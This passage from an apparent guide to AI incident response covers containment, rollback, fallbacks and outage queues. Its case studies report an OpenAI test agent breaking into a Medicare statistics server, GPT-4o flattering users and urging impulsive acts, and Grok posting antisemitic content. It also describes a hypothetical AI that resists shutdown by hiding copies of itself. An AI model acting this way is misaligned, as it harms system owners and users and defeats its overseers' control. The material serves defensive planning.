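| Standing instructions, users' prompts and the answers | What went in and what came out | Operator |
| Retrieved documents and stored memory | Whether bad text came from outside the model | Operator |
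| Tool calls, with their inputs and results | What an agent did, whatever it reported | Whoever runs the agent |
| Server, database and login logs | Effects on other systems | Each system's owner |

The Coalition also recommends recording times and session numbers, which let investigators match an answer in one log to an action in another. Responders should write down every containment step and who has handled the copies. A hospital that rents its model can't copy the weights, so it should ask the developer in writing to keep that version of the model. The saved prompts will contain patients' details and need the same protection as any medical record.

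Sometimes the only way to stop the harm also destroys evidence. Suppose the hospital can stop the wrong doses only by rolling back the system, and copying everything first would take 40 minutes. At 0.3 wrong doses an hour, waiting means about a one in five chance that another patient gets a wrong dose. The hospital should roll back at once, note exactly what it changed, and save whatever is left. An operator that keeps its logs on a separate system will rarely face this choice.

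### The Services Australia case

In the early hours of 19 June 2026 (still 18 June in the United States), an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Services Australia, a government agency, runs the site. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages that the government released in November to reconstruct what happened next.

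OpenAI had set the agent to research medical spending as part of an internal test. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then found a way to run commands on the Medicare server without an account or password. It read parts of internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, deleted data or kept its access.

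TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI discovered the break-in on 11 August while reviewing past agent runs for misbehaviour. It told Services Australia 30 days later, on 10 September. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that OpenAI attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts".

During those 30 days Services Australia didn't know about the security flaw, so it couldn't reduce the risk that someone else would find and use it. If a criminal had a 1% chance of finding it on any given day, the chance over 30 days would be about 26%. There is no sign that anyone else did find it.

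Late notice can also leave the victim without evidence. The agency's security team went through its logs to check that the agent had done only what OpenAI described. If a system deletes its logs after 60 days, the entries for 19 June disappear on 18 August, so a warning on 11 August would have left a week to save them and one on 10 September would have come too late. TechRadar lists three other Australian agencies that may have been affected, and they would have had the same problem.

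OpenAI had some reason to check before notifying an agency. Its review covered billions of runs, and a mistaken warning would have sent the agency looking for a break-in that never happened. But a short message saying which server an AI agent might have entered, how and when, would have let the agency test the vulnerability itself. European and Californian law both allow the sender to correct or complete a first report later.

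The agency was also slow to respond. OpenAI emailed a public inbox for security tips at 2:42 on a Thursday morning. Staff saw the email on Friday afternoon, started validating it on Monday and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday. They took the site offline at six that evening, more than five days after the email arrived. Services Australia has a security operations centre that works around the clock, so a phone call there might have saved most of that time.

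The agency rated the incident's impact "low", which fits the harm found by then. On the hospital's scale, an outsider running commands on a server would be level 3 until someone had ruled out worse. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute. The agency's security chief, who was also briefing ministers' advisers and arranging talks with OpenAI, said the initial effort had gone into verifying and fixing the problem. That was the right priority, since notifying the prime minister's office wouldn't have closed the security hole, but a liaison officer could have made the other calls in the meantime.

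In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee and described new internal measures for dealing with rogue agents, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. The Australian government plans AI safety legislation for 2027. None of the four duties in the table clearly required OpenAI to tell Services Australia anything, because the agent was internal and nobody was hurt. If Australia required developers to warn the owner of any system their agents enter without permission, and set New York's 72-hour deadline, a discovery on 11 August would have required a warning by 14 August, 27 days before OpenAI sent its email.

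## Stopping the harm

Once someone has declared an incident, the commander has to stop the harm, usually before anyone knows the cause. The options range from filtering out one kind of answer to switching off the whole model. A narrow measure keeps more of the service running, but responders have to know more about the failure before they can choose one.

### Mitigating before diagnosing

Site reliability engineers, who keep large online services running, have a rule that reducing the damage comes before looking for the cause. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, a guide for these engineers, warns that their first instinct in a major outage may be to look for the cause, and tells them to ignore that instinct. It compares them to pilots, who learn to keep the aircraft flying before they work out what is wrong with it.

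A simple calculation shows why stopping the harm should come before diagnosing the fault. Suppose a faulty dosing assistant causes 0.3 wrong doses an hour, finding the fault takes a week, and handing the work to pharmacists takes ten minutes. If the hospital diagnoses first, about 50 patients get a wrong dose. If it hands the work over first, the chance that any patient gets a wrong dose is about 5%. Engineers can still look for the cause during containment, as Microsoft recommends.

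Responders therefore need measures that work for many causes. Mace (2019), in *Spotlight on Cloud*, calls these generic mitigations, meaning actions responders can take before they fully understand the failure. Rollback is probably the most common. Another is to move users' requests from a faulty data centre to a healthy one, which helps whether the cause is a broken cable or a bad setting.

These measures still require some diagnosis. An article produced by the technical publisher O'Reilly with Google describes engineers who move requests away from servers with a bad update, then see the same errors half an hour later when the update reaches the next servers. The engineers need to know that the errors came with the update, but not which line of code is at fault.

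A mitigation can also make a failure worse. During a 15-minute YouTube outage in 2016, engineers tried load shedding, which means dropping some requests to relieve overloaded servers. This set off a cascading failure, in which the failure of one part causes others to fail. *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* (Walcer, Guliani and colleagues) concludes that the riskier a mitigation is, the more severe the outage should be to justify trying it. It also advises teams to test risky measures before they need them.

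### Six measures, from narrowest to widest

The times in this table are rough estimates for an organisation that has prepared each measure in advance.

| Measure | What it stops | How fast it acts | What it costs | Undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block an input or output | Requests or answers that match a pattern | Minutes to hours, because someone has to write and test the filter | Some harmless requests fail, and reworded harmful ones get through | Easy: remove the filter |
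| Remove a tool or permission | One kind of action, such as changing records | Minutes | Every task that needs the tool stops | Easy: restore the permission |
| Restrict users | Harm caused by, or falling on, particular people | Minutes | Innocent users may lose access | Easy, although some users may not come back |
| Slow the service | Overload, and part of any harm that grows with use | Minutes | Longer waits, while some harm continues | Easy: raise the limit again |
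| Roll back | Faults that a recent change introduced | Minutes to a day | Users lose the improvements in the newer version, possibly including safety fixes | Harder if people have since stored data in the old version's format |
| Suspend | Everything the model would have done next | Minutes, if the off switch works | The whole function, unless there is a fallback | Technically easy, but only safe once someone has checked the model |

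Blocking works best when the harmful text has a recognisable form. For example, an attacker can hide instructions in an ordinary-looking message by using characters that are invisible on a screen but that a language model can read. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) shows code that engineers added to strip such characters from users' requests. A wrong dose is harder to filter because it looks like a right one. If most of the errors involve insulin, the hospital could hide every suggestion about insulin, right or wrong. Microsoft considers block lists necessary in the first hours but useless as a permanent solution, because attackers adapt.

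Removing a permission works well for agents. If an agent can read and change patient records, taking away its ability to change them stops it from making wrong entries, although it may still give wrong advice. The agent might have another way in, such as a password it has found, so staff should change any passwords it may have seen and end its open sessions. They should also look for jobs it has scheduled, since these can keep running after the agent loses its tools.

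Restricting users makes sense when one person is causing the trouble. In one of Chen and colleagues' cases, a malicious user was bypassing a limit on request size, so engineers blocked that user and began enforcing the limit properly. Restricting individual users makes less sense when the model will do the same harm for anyone who asks. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (January 2026) reported that X was planning to remove users who generated sexualised images of minors with its chatbot Grok, apparently instead of changing Grok to prevent such images. Those bans would not stop other users from generating them. An operator can also limit access to the people best able to catch mistakes, for example by leaving the dosing assistant on for pharmacists but not for nurses.

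Slowing the service usually relieves overloaded servers and can also give people time to check answers. If a hospital's AI assistant produces 200 suggestions an hour and pharmacists can check 60, the hospital could cap suggestions at 60 an hour and use printed tables for the rest.

Suspending the system requires the least knowledge of the fault. Google recommends considering it when a bug may be corrupting data beyond recovery, because freezing the system prevents further damage. How disruptive a suspension is depends mainly on what can replace the system in the meantime.

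Responders don't have to try the measures in this order. Suppose the hospital could write a filter in half an hour that would catch 80% of the wrong doses. With that filter, about 0.6 wrong doses would still reach patients over an eight-hour night. Suspending the assistant within five minutes would cut that to about 0.03 if pharmacists then caught every wrong dose, though they would have to work overtime. It is better to suspend first and restore the safe parts later when a fallback is ready. A dispatch centre with no fallback may have to start with a narrow measure and widen it only if that fails.

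### What ended incidents at Microsoft

Chen and colleagues' study is useful evidence on which measures engineers actually use. They examined incidents in Microsoft's generative AI cloud services, including the service that gives companies access to OpenAI's models, from June 2020 to February 2024. They drew general statistics from hundreds of thousands of incidents, but to study fixes they selected severe incidents with a detailed account of the cause and excluded false alarms. Two researchers independently labelled each of these severe incidents with its main symptom, cause and fix. They agreed closely on the fixes, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

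| What ended the incident | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc fix | 22.4% | Engineers limited how fast one customer could send requests |
| Recovery without intervention | 19.7% | The software's automatic retries succeeded |
| Rollback | 15.2% | Engineers returned users in some regions to earlier software for running the model |
| Configuration fix | 13.0% | Engineers turned off a failing feature |
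| Infrastructure fix | 12.1% | Engineers added or restarted servers |
| Fix by a customer or partner | 10.0% | A customer rewrote its prompts |
| Code fix | 7.6% | Engineers added the filter for invisible characters |

The engineers evidently followed the rule of mitigating first. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the incidents, but code fixes ended only 7.6%, so at least 64% of the incidents caused by code bugs must have ended another way. Chen and colleagues attribute this to deadlines, since a code fix has to go through design, testing and release.

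Rollback's 15.2% consists of 8.9% for software and 6.3% for settings. This figure isn't a success rate, because rollback can only help when a change caused the incident, and engineers don't record every rollback they considered or tried without success. A team whose failures mostly follow updates could reasonably expect to use rollback much more often.

AI incidents took longer to mitigate than incidents in Microsoft's other cloud services, averaging 1.12 time units against 0.65. Microsoft didn't let the researchers publish actual hours or counts. In the other services, ad hoc fixes ended 54.7% of incidents, which suggests that AI teams had fewer quick remedies available. Incidents with a written troubleshooting guide ended sooner, though this may be partly because people write guides for familiar problems.

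Applying these shares to a model giving dangerous answers is risky because only 14.5% of the incidents involved bad outputs or faulty content filters. About half involved slow or unreliable service, and another 36% involved failed deployments. An overloaded server may well recover by itself in an hour, but a hospital can't wait to see whether a model will stop giving wrong doses. The sample also leaves out incidents that nobody could explain, and it ends in early 2024, before companies used agents widely.

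### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company acknowledged that this could endanger users' mental health.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff watched early use for two days and by Sunday had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday they started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

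Changing the prompt was fast, but OpenAI expected it to remove much of the harm, not all of it. The rollback was slower because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. But it didn't require a diagnosis, because going back to the old version removed all the new changes at once. OpenAI was still investigating the cause after the rollback, and its early view was that several changes, each harmless alone, had combined to cause the flattery.

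OpenAI doesn't discuss suspending ChatGPT. A suspension would have been hard to justify, because ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the company could restore the older version they had used until that Thursday.

But the harm continued for several days, because users had the new model at full strength from Friday until late Sunday and some had a milder form until Tuesday. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that ChatGPT supported delusions and destructive ideas. Nobody has published a count of the people harmed, and it would be difficult to tell afterwards whether the update had pushed someone towards a bad decision.

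OpenAI spent most of the delay deciding that something was wrong, so a faster rollback would have saved a day at most. It could have acted on weaker evidence, because a mistaken rollback would have deprived users of a few days of improvements, while leaving a harmful version in place exposed a very large number of people to it. Before the release, some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because its measurements and a small user trial looked good. It later called that the wrong decision.

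### xAI's suspension of Grok on X

In July 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, praised Hitler and posted antisemitic messages on X, which xAI also owned. People could make it reply in public by typing its name in a post. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update to the software around the model had added old instructions at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July. These included instructions to reply like a human, to match the tone of the post, and not to fear offending people who are "politically correct".

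Staff noticed the replies the next morning and began investigating. They ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions one at a time to see which ones caused the behaviour. According to *Groks instructies*, a web page that reproduces xAI's full statement, the company disabled the bot on X at about 3:13 pm, 16 hours after the update and at least three hours after staff had noticed the problem. Staff deleted the instructions only after finding the cause.

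xAI's stated reason for suspending the bot was that people were increasingly abusing it. The measure was well targeted, since it left every other service that used Grok running. Rolling back the model would have achieved nothing. Jewish Insider obtained a letter in which xAI's head of legal affairs told members of Congress that the model itself had not changed. Outsiders can't easily check this, and some of the lawmakers had suspected that the fault lay in the model's training.

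Meanwhile the bot kept posting, repeating one antisemitic trope over 100 times in an hour, according to the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) from Senator Hickenlooper's office. It also gave detailed suggestions for breaking into a user's house and sexually assaulting him. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes neo-Nazi accounts goading it into recommending a second Holocaust. Because Grok tended to echo earlier posts in a thread, each hateful reply could prompt more.

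Leaving the bot on for those three hours is hard to defend. Engineers could have switched off the public bot and tested the instructions on a private copy, and people would have lost little by waiting a day for its replies. xAI gave no reason in its statement for doing so.

A rollback might also have worked if engineers had undone every change from the previous day, including changes outside the model. Google advises engineers to ask what changed most recently in a system. But Elon Musk, xAI's owner, had publicly announced a big improvement to Grok a few days earlier, and an engineer who undid only that update would have missed the one xAI later blamed.

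Suspending the bot didn't remove what it had already posted. About three hours later, Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) reported that xAI was still working to delete posts. The company said it had also acted to block hate speech before Grok could post it. Because xAI owned the network, it could delete the posts themselves, but not screenshots of them.

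### Where rollback fails

A rollback doesn't help if the earlier version has the same fault. The fault may have gone unnoticed for months, or it may be in something that both versions use, such as the servers in Anthropic's case. Engineers can check by giving the old version some of the prompts that failed. If the fault affects 10% of such prompts at random, testing 30 of them gives a 96% chance of seeing it at least once. According to O'Reilly's article, far too many teams think they have a safe rollback and learn during an outage that they don't.

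After a rollback, stored memory can carry a fault into the restored version. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) describes an agent's configuration as its model, prompts, memory, tools, coordination logic and constraints. Restoring only the model leaves the rest unchanged. Suppose a faulty dosing assistant has saved a note that a patient tolerates 40 units of insulin, when the right figure is 14. After the rollback, a sound model reads the note and suggests 40.

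OpenAI found that in some cases ChatGPT's memory of a user made the flattery worse, although it had no evidence that memory did so generally. An open conversation can have a similar effect, because the model's earlier answers are part of its input for the next one. After a rollback, an operator should therefore end open conversations and set aside any memory written since the fault began. Users will also lose correct notes this way, so it is better to quarantine the notes than to delete them.

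A rollback also cannot undo what an agent has already done in other systems, as Lonkar points out. Each action needs its own repair, and some repairs are only partial. Staff can restore a deleted record if there is a backup. A bank might be able to recall a payment. A hospital can quickly correct a wrong entry, but if a nurse has already acted on it, the patient may need treatment.

Reviewing an agent's actions can take a lot of work even if most of them were right. Suppose an agent makes 600 changes to customers' accounts before anyone notices that some are wrong. If each takes two minutes to check, the review takes 20 hours of staff time, even if it finds only 30 errors. Staff should start with actions that haven't taken effect yet, since cancelling a pending payment is much easier than recovering one that has gone through. They also have to trace what followed from each error. If the agent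 entered the wrong bank account for a supplier and then paid three invoices, staff have to try to recover those payments as well as correct the account number.

It is therefore important to limit what agents can do without approval. If an agent needs a person's consent to delete anything permanently, responders may never face damage they can't repair.

### Automatic circuit-breakers and graduated escalation

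Some failures could move too fast for a commander to manage. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes a way to contain them. It addresses catastrophes in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Where people can still regain control, it proposes different responses depending on whether the AI is working against them.

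Accidental loss of control might occur when many agents react to one another faster than people can follow, for example when competing for electricity or money. No agent is trying to prevent a shutdown in such cases, so disconnecting the agents from one another should end the incident. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers, automatic cut-offs that organisations install beforehand and can reset quickly. He compares them to the rules that halt share trading in a crash and the systems that shut down a nuclear reactor. Inside one company, they could be automatic off switches, limits on how fast an agent may act, or points where a person must approve the next step.

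In adversarial loss of control, an AI system deliberately resists. It may adapt to each measure, so Gruetzemacher wants people to authorise a series of increasingly severe steps and keep each in force until they have verified that the danger is gone. He divides both kinds of incident into three classes:

- In class 0, a developer or another organisation can contain the incident with local measures, up to shutting down a single data centre.
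- In class 1, authorities shut down groups of data centres or parts of the network.
- In class 2, they shut down critical infrastructure such as electricity, accepting catastrophic damage in order to prevent something worse.

Most of the failures in earlier sections would need at most class 0 measures, and many wouldn't meet his definition of loss of control.

Circuit-breakers can trip by mistake. If a breaker checks a system every minute and trips falsely once in 100,000 checks, it will cut the system off about five times a year. That rate is acceptable for a coding agent but not for a national power grid, and Gruetzemacher generally advises against automatic breakers for class 2. He also wants a damaged breaker to leave the system disconnected. That makes sense for the coding agent, but an ambulance service that depends on a model would need a fallback before disconnection would be safe.

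A breaker that protects one part of a system can endanger the whole. In Texas in 2021, generators that disconnected to avoid damage could have brought down the entire grid. AI breakers might create a similar danger if they switched hundreds of companies' systems to the same backup supplier at once.

The proposal is a conceptual framework, and nobody has tested it on a real loss of control. Markets and reactors have agreed measurements that trigger a halt, such as a fall in share prices, but AI has no comparable measure of control. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification outside his framework and argues that a response should work even when they are poor. That is difficult to reconcile with his distinction between accidental and adversarial cases, because responders need to know which kind they face to judge whether a quick reset is safe. If they mistake a resisting system for an accident,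 they may turn it back on within minutes.

Gruetzemacher requires responders to remove the threat before they relax containment, because otherwise the original situation returns. After an accident, this may only mean disabling whatever let the agents coordinate. An adversarial system could be much harder to remove. In his hypothetical example, it hides pieces of itself on many people's devices, along with a program that watches the news and restarts it when containment ends. Ordinary agent failures need the same precaution on a smaller scale. Before restoring an agent's network access, staff should cancel its scheduled jobs, replace any passwords it could have copied and look for other copies of it that are still running.

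## Keeping essential services running without the model

Patients still need correct doses after a faulty AI dosing assistant is switched off, so the operator needs a fallback as soon as containment begins. A fallback's usefulness depends on how soon it starts, how much work it can do and how much it has in common with the failed system.

### Five kinds of fallback

The delays in this table are rough estimates.

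| Fallback | Delay before it works | Capacity | What it may share with the failed system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Minutes if they are on duty, hours if someone has to call them in | Low, and it falls as they tire | Login and records |
| Fixed rules or older software | Minutes if it is still running, days if someone has to reinstall it | High, but only for cases the rules cover | Databases and network |
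| Earlier model | Minutes to a day | Usually close to normal | Supplier, servers, prompts, stored memory and possibly the fault |
| Another supplier | Seconds if the switch is automatic and tested, otherwise days | Whatever the contract allows, if the supplier has room | Cloud provider, retrieved documents and the operator's own routing software |
| Safe stop | Seconds | None, because the function stops | Sensors, communications and the staff who restart it |

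An earlier model is often the easiest fallback to switch to, but it also shares the most with the model that failed. It usually runs on the same servers and network, and *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* found that infrastructure was the main cause of the Microsoft incidents it covered.

Switching to another supplier avoids that problem, but a prompt written for one model may work badly with another. A hospital should therefore test the second model on its bank of old prescriptions well before it has to switch. It could also send the second supplier 5% of its ordinary work, which would reveal an expired password but not whether the supplier could take the other 95%. Suppliers can't easily add capacity at short notice. In Runtime's *As AI adoption surges, AI uptime remains a big problem*, Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, says AI chips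 don't behave like separate computers that a company can scale across.

Fixed rules are less flexible than a model, but staff know which problems the rules will miss. For example, a rule-based checker compares each prescription with a list of dangerous combinations, so it would miss a doctor's typed comment that the patient is already taking something else. A small model running on the operator's own machines could read that comment. Notebookcheck (2026) considers such a model a better backup than a second subscription, though it acknowledges that the small model doesn't match the large cloud models. A hospital might use it to sort requests but not to suggest doses.

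A safe stop suits functions where doing nothing is safer than doing the job badly. An automated vehicle that can't safely continue its trip, for example, enters a stable state called the minimal risk condition, such as being parked off the road. An agent that pays invoices can usually stop for a day too, but ambulance dispatch can't.

### How a queue grows and clears

Suppose a group of hospitals sends 600 requests an hour to a model that checks prescriptions. The model fails, and 20 staff take over, each handling 15 requests an hour. Together they handle 300, so another 300 join the queue every hour, and 1,200 are waiting after four hours. The model then returns and handles 900 an hour. New requests keep arriving, so the queue shrinks by only 300 an hour and takes four more hours to clear. In general,

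time to clear = length of outage × (arrivals − fallback capacity) ÷ (restored capacity − arrivals).

If the restored model handled 700 an hour, clearing the queue would take 12 hours. At 600 an hour, the queue would never clear unless the 20 staff stayed on and brought the total back to 900. Managers should therefore check the queue before sending anyone home.

Serving urgent requests first doesn't shorten the queue, but it changes who waits in it. Suppose 60 of the 600 hourly requests are urgent.

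| Hour | Urgent requests handled | Ordinary requests handled | Waiting at the end of the hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| 2 | 60 | 240 | 600 |
| 3 | 60 | 240 | 900 |
| 4 | 60 | 240 | 1,200 |
| 5 (model returns) | 60 | 840 | 900 |
| 6 | 60 | 840 | 600 |
| 7 | 60 | 840 | 300 |
| 8 | 60 | 840 | 0 |

During the outage, the 20 staff together finish a request every 12 seconds on average, so an urgent request usually waits only seconds if they take urgent requests first. The longest wait for an ordinary request is then about two hours and 13 minutes. If staff took requests in order of arrival, the longest wait would be two hours, only slightly shorter, and an urgent request would be as likely as any other to wait that long.

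Somebody has to decide which requests are urgent. If reading and sorting each one takes 30 seconds, sorting 600 an hour occupies five of the 20 staff. The other 15 can handle 225 requests an hour, so the queue reaches 1,500 after four hours. Sorting by information already in the computer system, such as the ward or the drug, takes much less staff time, and nurses can phone in the exceptions. Staff should also re-sort the queue from time to time, because a routine prescription becomes urgent when the patient is about to run out of tablets.

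Handling urgent requests first works only while staff can keep up with them. If 400 of the 600 requests an hour were urgent and staff could handle only 300, the urgent queue would grow by 100 an hour, and ordinary requests would wait until the model returned. The hospitals would then need a second fallback, such as a rule-based checker. If it could safely settle 60% of all requests, the remaining 240 an hour would be few enough for staff to handle without a queue.

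Requests may also multiply during an outage. *FailureAtlas* (2026), which classifies failures in the software that connects applications to several model suppliers, includes retry policies that amplify errors instead of absorbing them. If a program resends every unanswered request three times, 600 requests an hour can become 2,400. Staff taking over from the model need a way to discard the duplicate requests.

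### Whether staff can still do the work

The queue example assumes that staff check prescriptions as well as they did before they had the model. The best-known evidence against that assumption comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021.

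The AI marked possible growths on the screen. After it was introduced, it was on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared these unassisted examinations with ones from the three months before the AI arrived. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But the number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

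The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, which makes it hard to tell whether the AI caused the fall in detection. The centres also became much busier. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let them take more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London argues that the extra work might explain the lower detection rate. He also doubts that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience would lose real skill in three months, though they might have changed their habits.

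The results on days with AI add to the doubt. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% before they had it, although that difference could be chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors who had already become worse at working without it. But a change in patients or workload would also lower detection on days with and without AI.

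A later Norwegian trial found no significant loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors before, during and after their use of AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before and 27.2% after, a difference that chance could easily explain. Less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 36.3%, which was also not a significant change after adjusting for differences between patients, and some of them did few examinations in the last phase.

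The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any effect may fade once people work without AI for a while. An operator facing an outage should worry more about the Polish result, because its staff will have been relying on the model until it failed.

Evidence of deskilling is still thin. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence only in the Polish study, which Budzyń and colleagues describe as hypothesis-generating. Its colonoscopy figure is not a reliable estimate for pharmacists. But if the pharmacists in the earlier example also lost about a fifth of their detection rate, they would catch 59% of dangerous errors instead of 75%, and miss one every six hours instead of every ten.

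Hospitals can test whether staff work as well without AI as the fallback plan assumes. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study, recommend auditing staff separately with and without AI and scheduling regular periods of work or simulation with it switched off. For pharmacists, an hour a month working through old prescriptions without the model might be enough for this test, and the same sessions would give them practice if they fall short.

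### When the second supplier fails too

The standard remedy for an outage is a second supplier, and three overlapping outages on 3 September 2026 severely tested it. According to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, Anthropic and xAI began reporting problems within minutes of each other, shortly after 9:25 am Eastern time, and OpenAI followed at 10:43. The three confirmed outages overlapped for more than an hour, and all the services were back by 1:07 pm.

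Operators who had planned for one supplier to fail could still have problems when several failed at once. International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* reports that Cursor, the AI coding tool, had trouble despite using models from several suppliers, because Grok and Claude were failing at the same time. Two older Claude models also had errors, so they wouldn't have been a reliable fallback.

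OpenAI told WIRED that a routing error had made ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex unavailable to some users. SpaceX, which runs Grok, blamed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. Anthropic said it had identified the cause of Claude's errors but declined to comment to WIRED. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* notes that the providers identified no common cause, so the overlap could be a coincidence or the result of a shared dependency that outsiders can't see.

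Alternatively, one outage may have helped cause the next by sending users to rival services. ChatGPT went down more than an hour after Claude and Grok, which is consistent with displaced users overloading it. But OpenAI attributed its outage to a routing error, and Claude and Grok failed so close together that a rush of users from one probably didn't bring down the other. eWeek's *ChatGPT Outage Hits Thousands of Users Worldwide, OpenAI Investigates* reported that during an earlier ChatGPT outage, Claude and Gemini had minor traffic spikes while most rival services remained stable. This is weak evidence against the idea, because a larger outage at a busier hour could displace many more people.

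Outages are common enough that two AI suppliers could be down at the same time by chance. Anthropic reported that the Claude API was available about 99.05% of the time over the 90 days to late April 2026, which Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) equates to roughly 20 hours of disruption. If each supplier is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year, and their outages are independent, two suppliers will be down together for about 53 minutes a year and three for about half a minute.

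But outages aren't spread evenly over the week. Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, analysed status-page records from OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI up to August 2024 and found strong weekly patterns in OpenAI's and Anthropic's failures. If all outages fell within the same 40 working hours each week, two suppliers would be down together for 3.7 hours a year and three for about nine minutes, even if their outages had no shared cause. An overlap of more than an hour would still be unusual, but less surprising. Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024) reported that ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity had already failed on the same morning in June 2024.

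A second supplier is still well worth having. In the clustered example, it cuts downtime from 88 hours a year to under four, provided the switchover works and the second supplier has enough spare capacity. Ambulance dispatch needs a fallback for the remaining hours that doesn't depend on any AI supplier, such as phones and paper maps.

Operators should read published availability figures carefully when they make such estimates. Chu and colleagues explain that OpenAI counts a minute of partial outage as 0.3 of a minute. A hospital whose requests fail during that minute loses all of it. By the same method, 1,675 minutes of partial outages on Anthropic's API would count as 502. The records are also old, and disruption has since become more frequent. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* cites an analysis of user complaints about four major AI apps, which found six days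 of heavy disruption in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 a year later.

Chu and colleagues also show why operators shouldn't wait to see whether an outage will be short. During a ChatGPT outage on 10 April 2024, OpenAI's engineers took two hours and 43 minutes to identify the problem, so for most of the outage nobody could have told customers how much longer it would last. The engineers then deployed a fix in ten minutes and took seven more to confirm that it worked.

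With automatic switching to a backup, or failover, staff are not tempted to wait. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), a study of 156 severe incidents, recommends more use of failover. But the switching software can also fail. *FailureAtlas* lists a fault in which the counter tracking how many requests a supplier will accept never resets after an error, which could keep a healthy supplier out of use. A chatbot's replacement also needs the conversation so far, or a customer halfway through a complaint will have to start again.

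### Waymo and the San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out across the city and at one point affected 130,000 electricity customers. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had a fallback for situations its cars could not handle confidently, but the blackout caused many of them to need it at once. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

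Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that their choice is safe. In a statement reproduced in CleanTechnica's *Autonomously Navigating the Real World* (2025), Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day. But requests for confirmation spiked that day and created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo's figure counts only successful crossings, so it doesn't show how often cars got stuck.

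The whole fleet relied on the same remote workers as a fallback. A small team can support many cars if they need help at random times, but in a blackout they all need it on the same afternoon. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 20 workers serve 1,000 cars and each request takes a minute, so the workers can handle 1,200 requests an hour. If each car needs help after five hours of driving, about 200 requests arrive an hour. If each needs help after 15 minutes of driving, requests arrive faster than the workers can handle them, and a queue soon builds. Each car then spends about 35 of every 50 minutes stopped, so roughly 700 of the 1,000 are stopped at any moment.

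The power cut may also have strained the connection between the cars and the workers. TechYes' *Waymo san francisco power outage* notes that the workers rely on live and recorded video from the cars, and that mobile bandwidth may be scarce in a blackout. This is conjecture, and Waymo's explanation mentions only the surge in requests.

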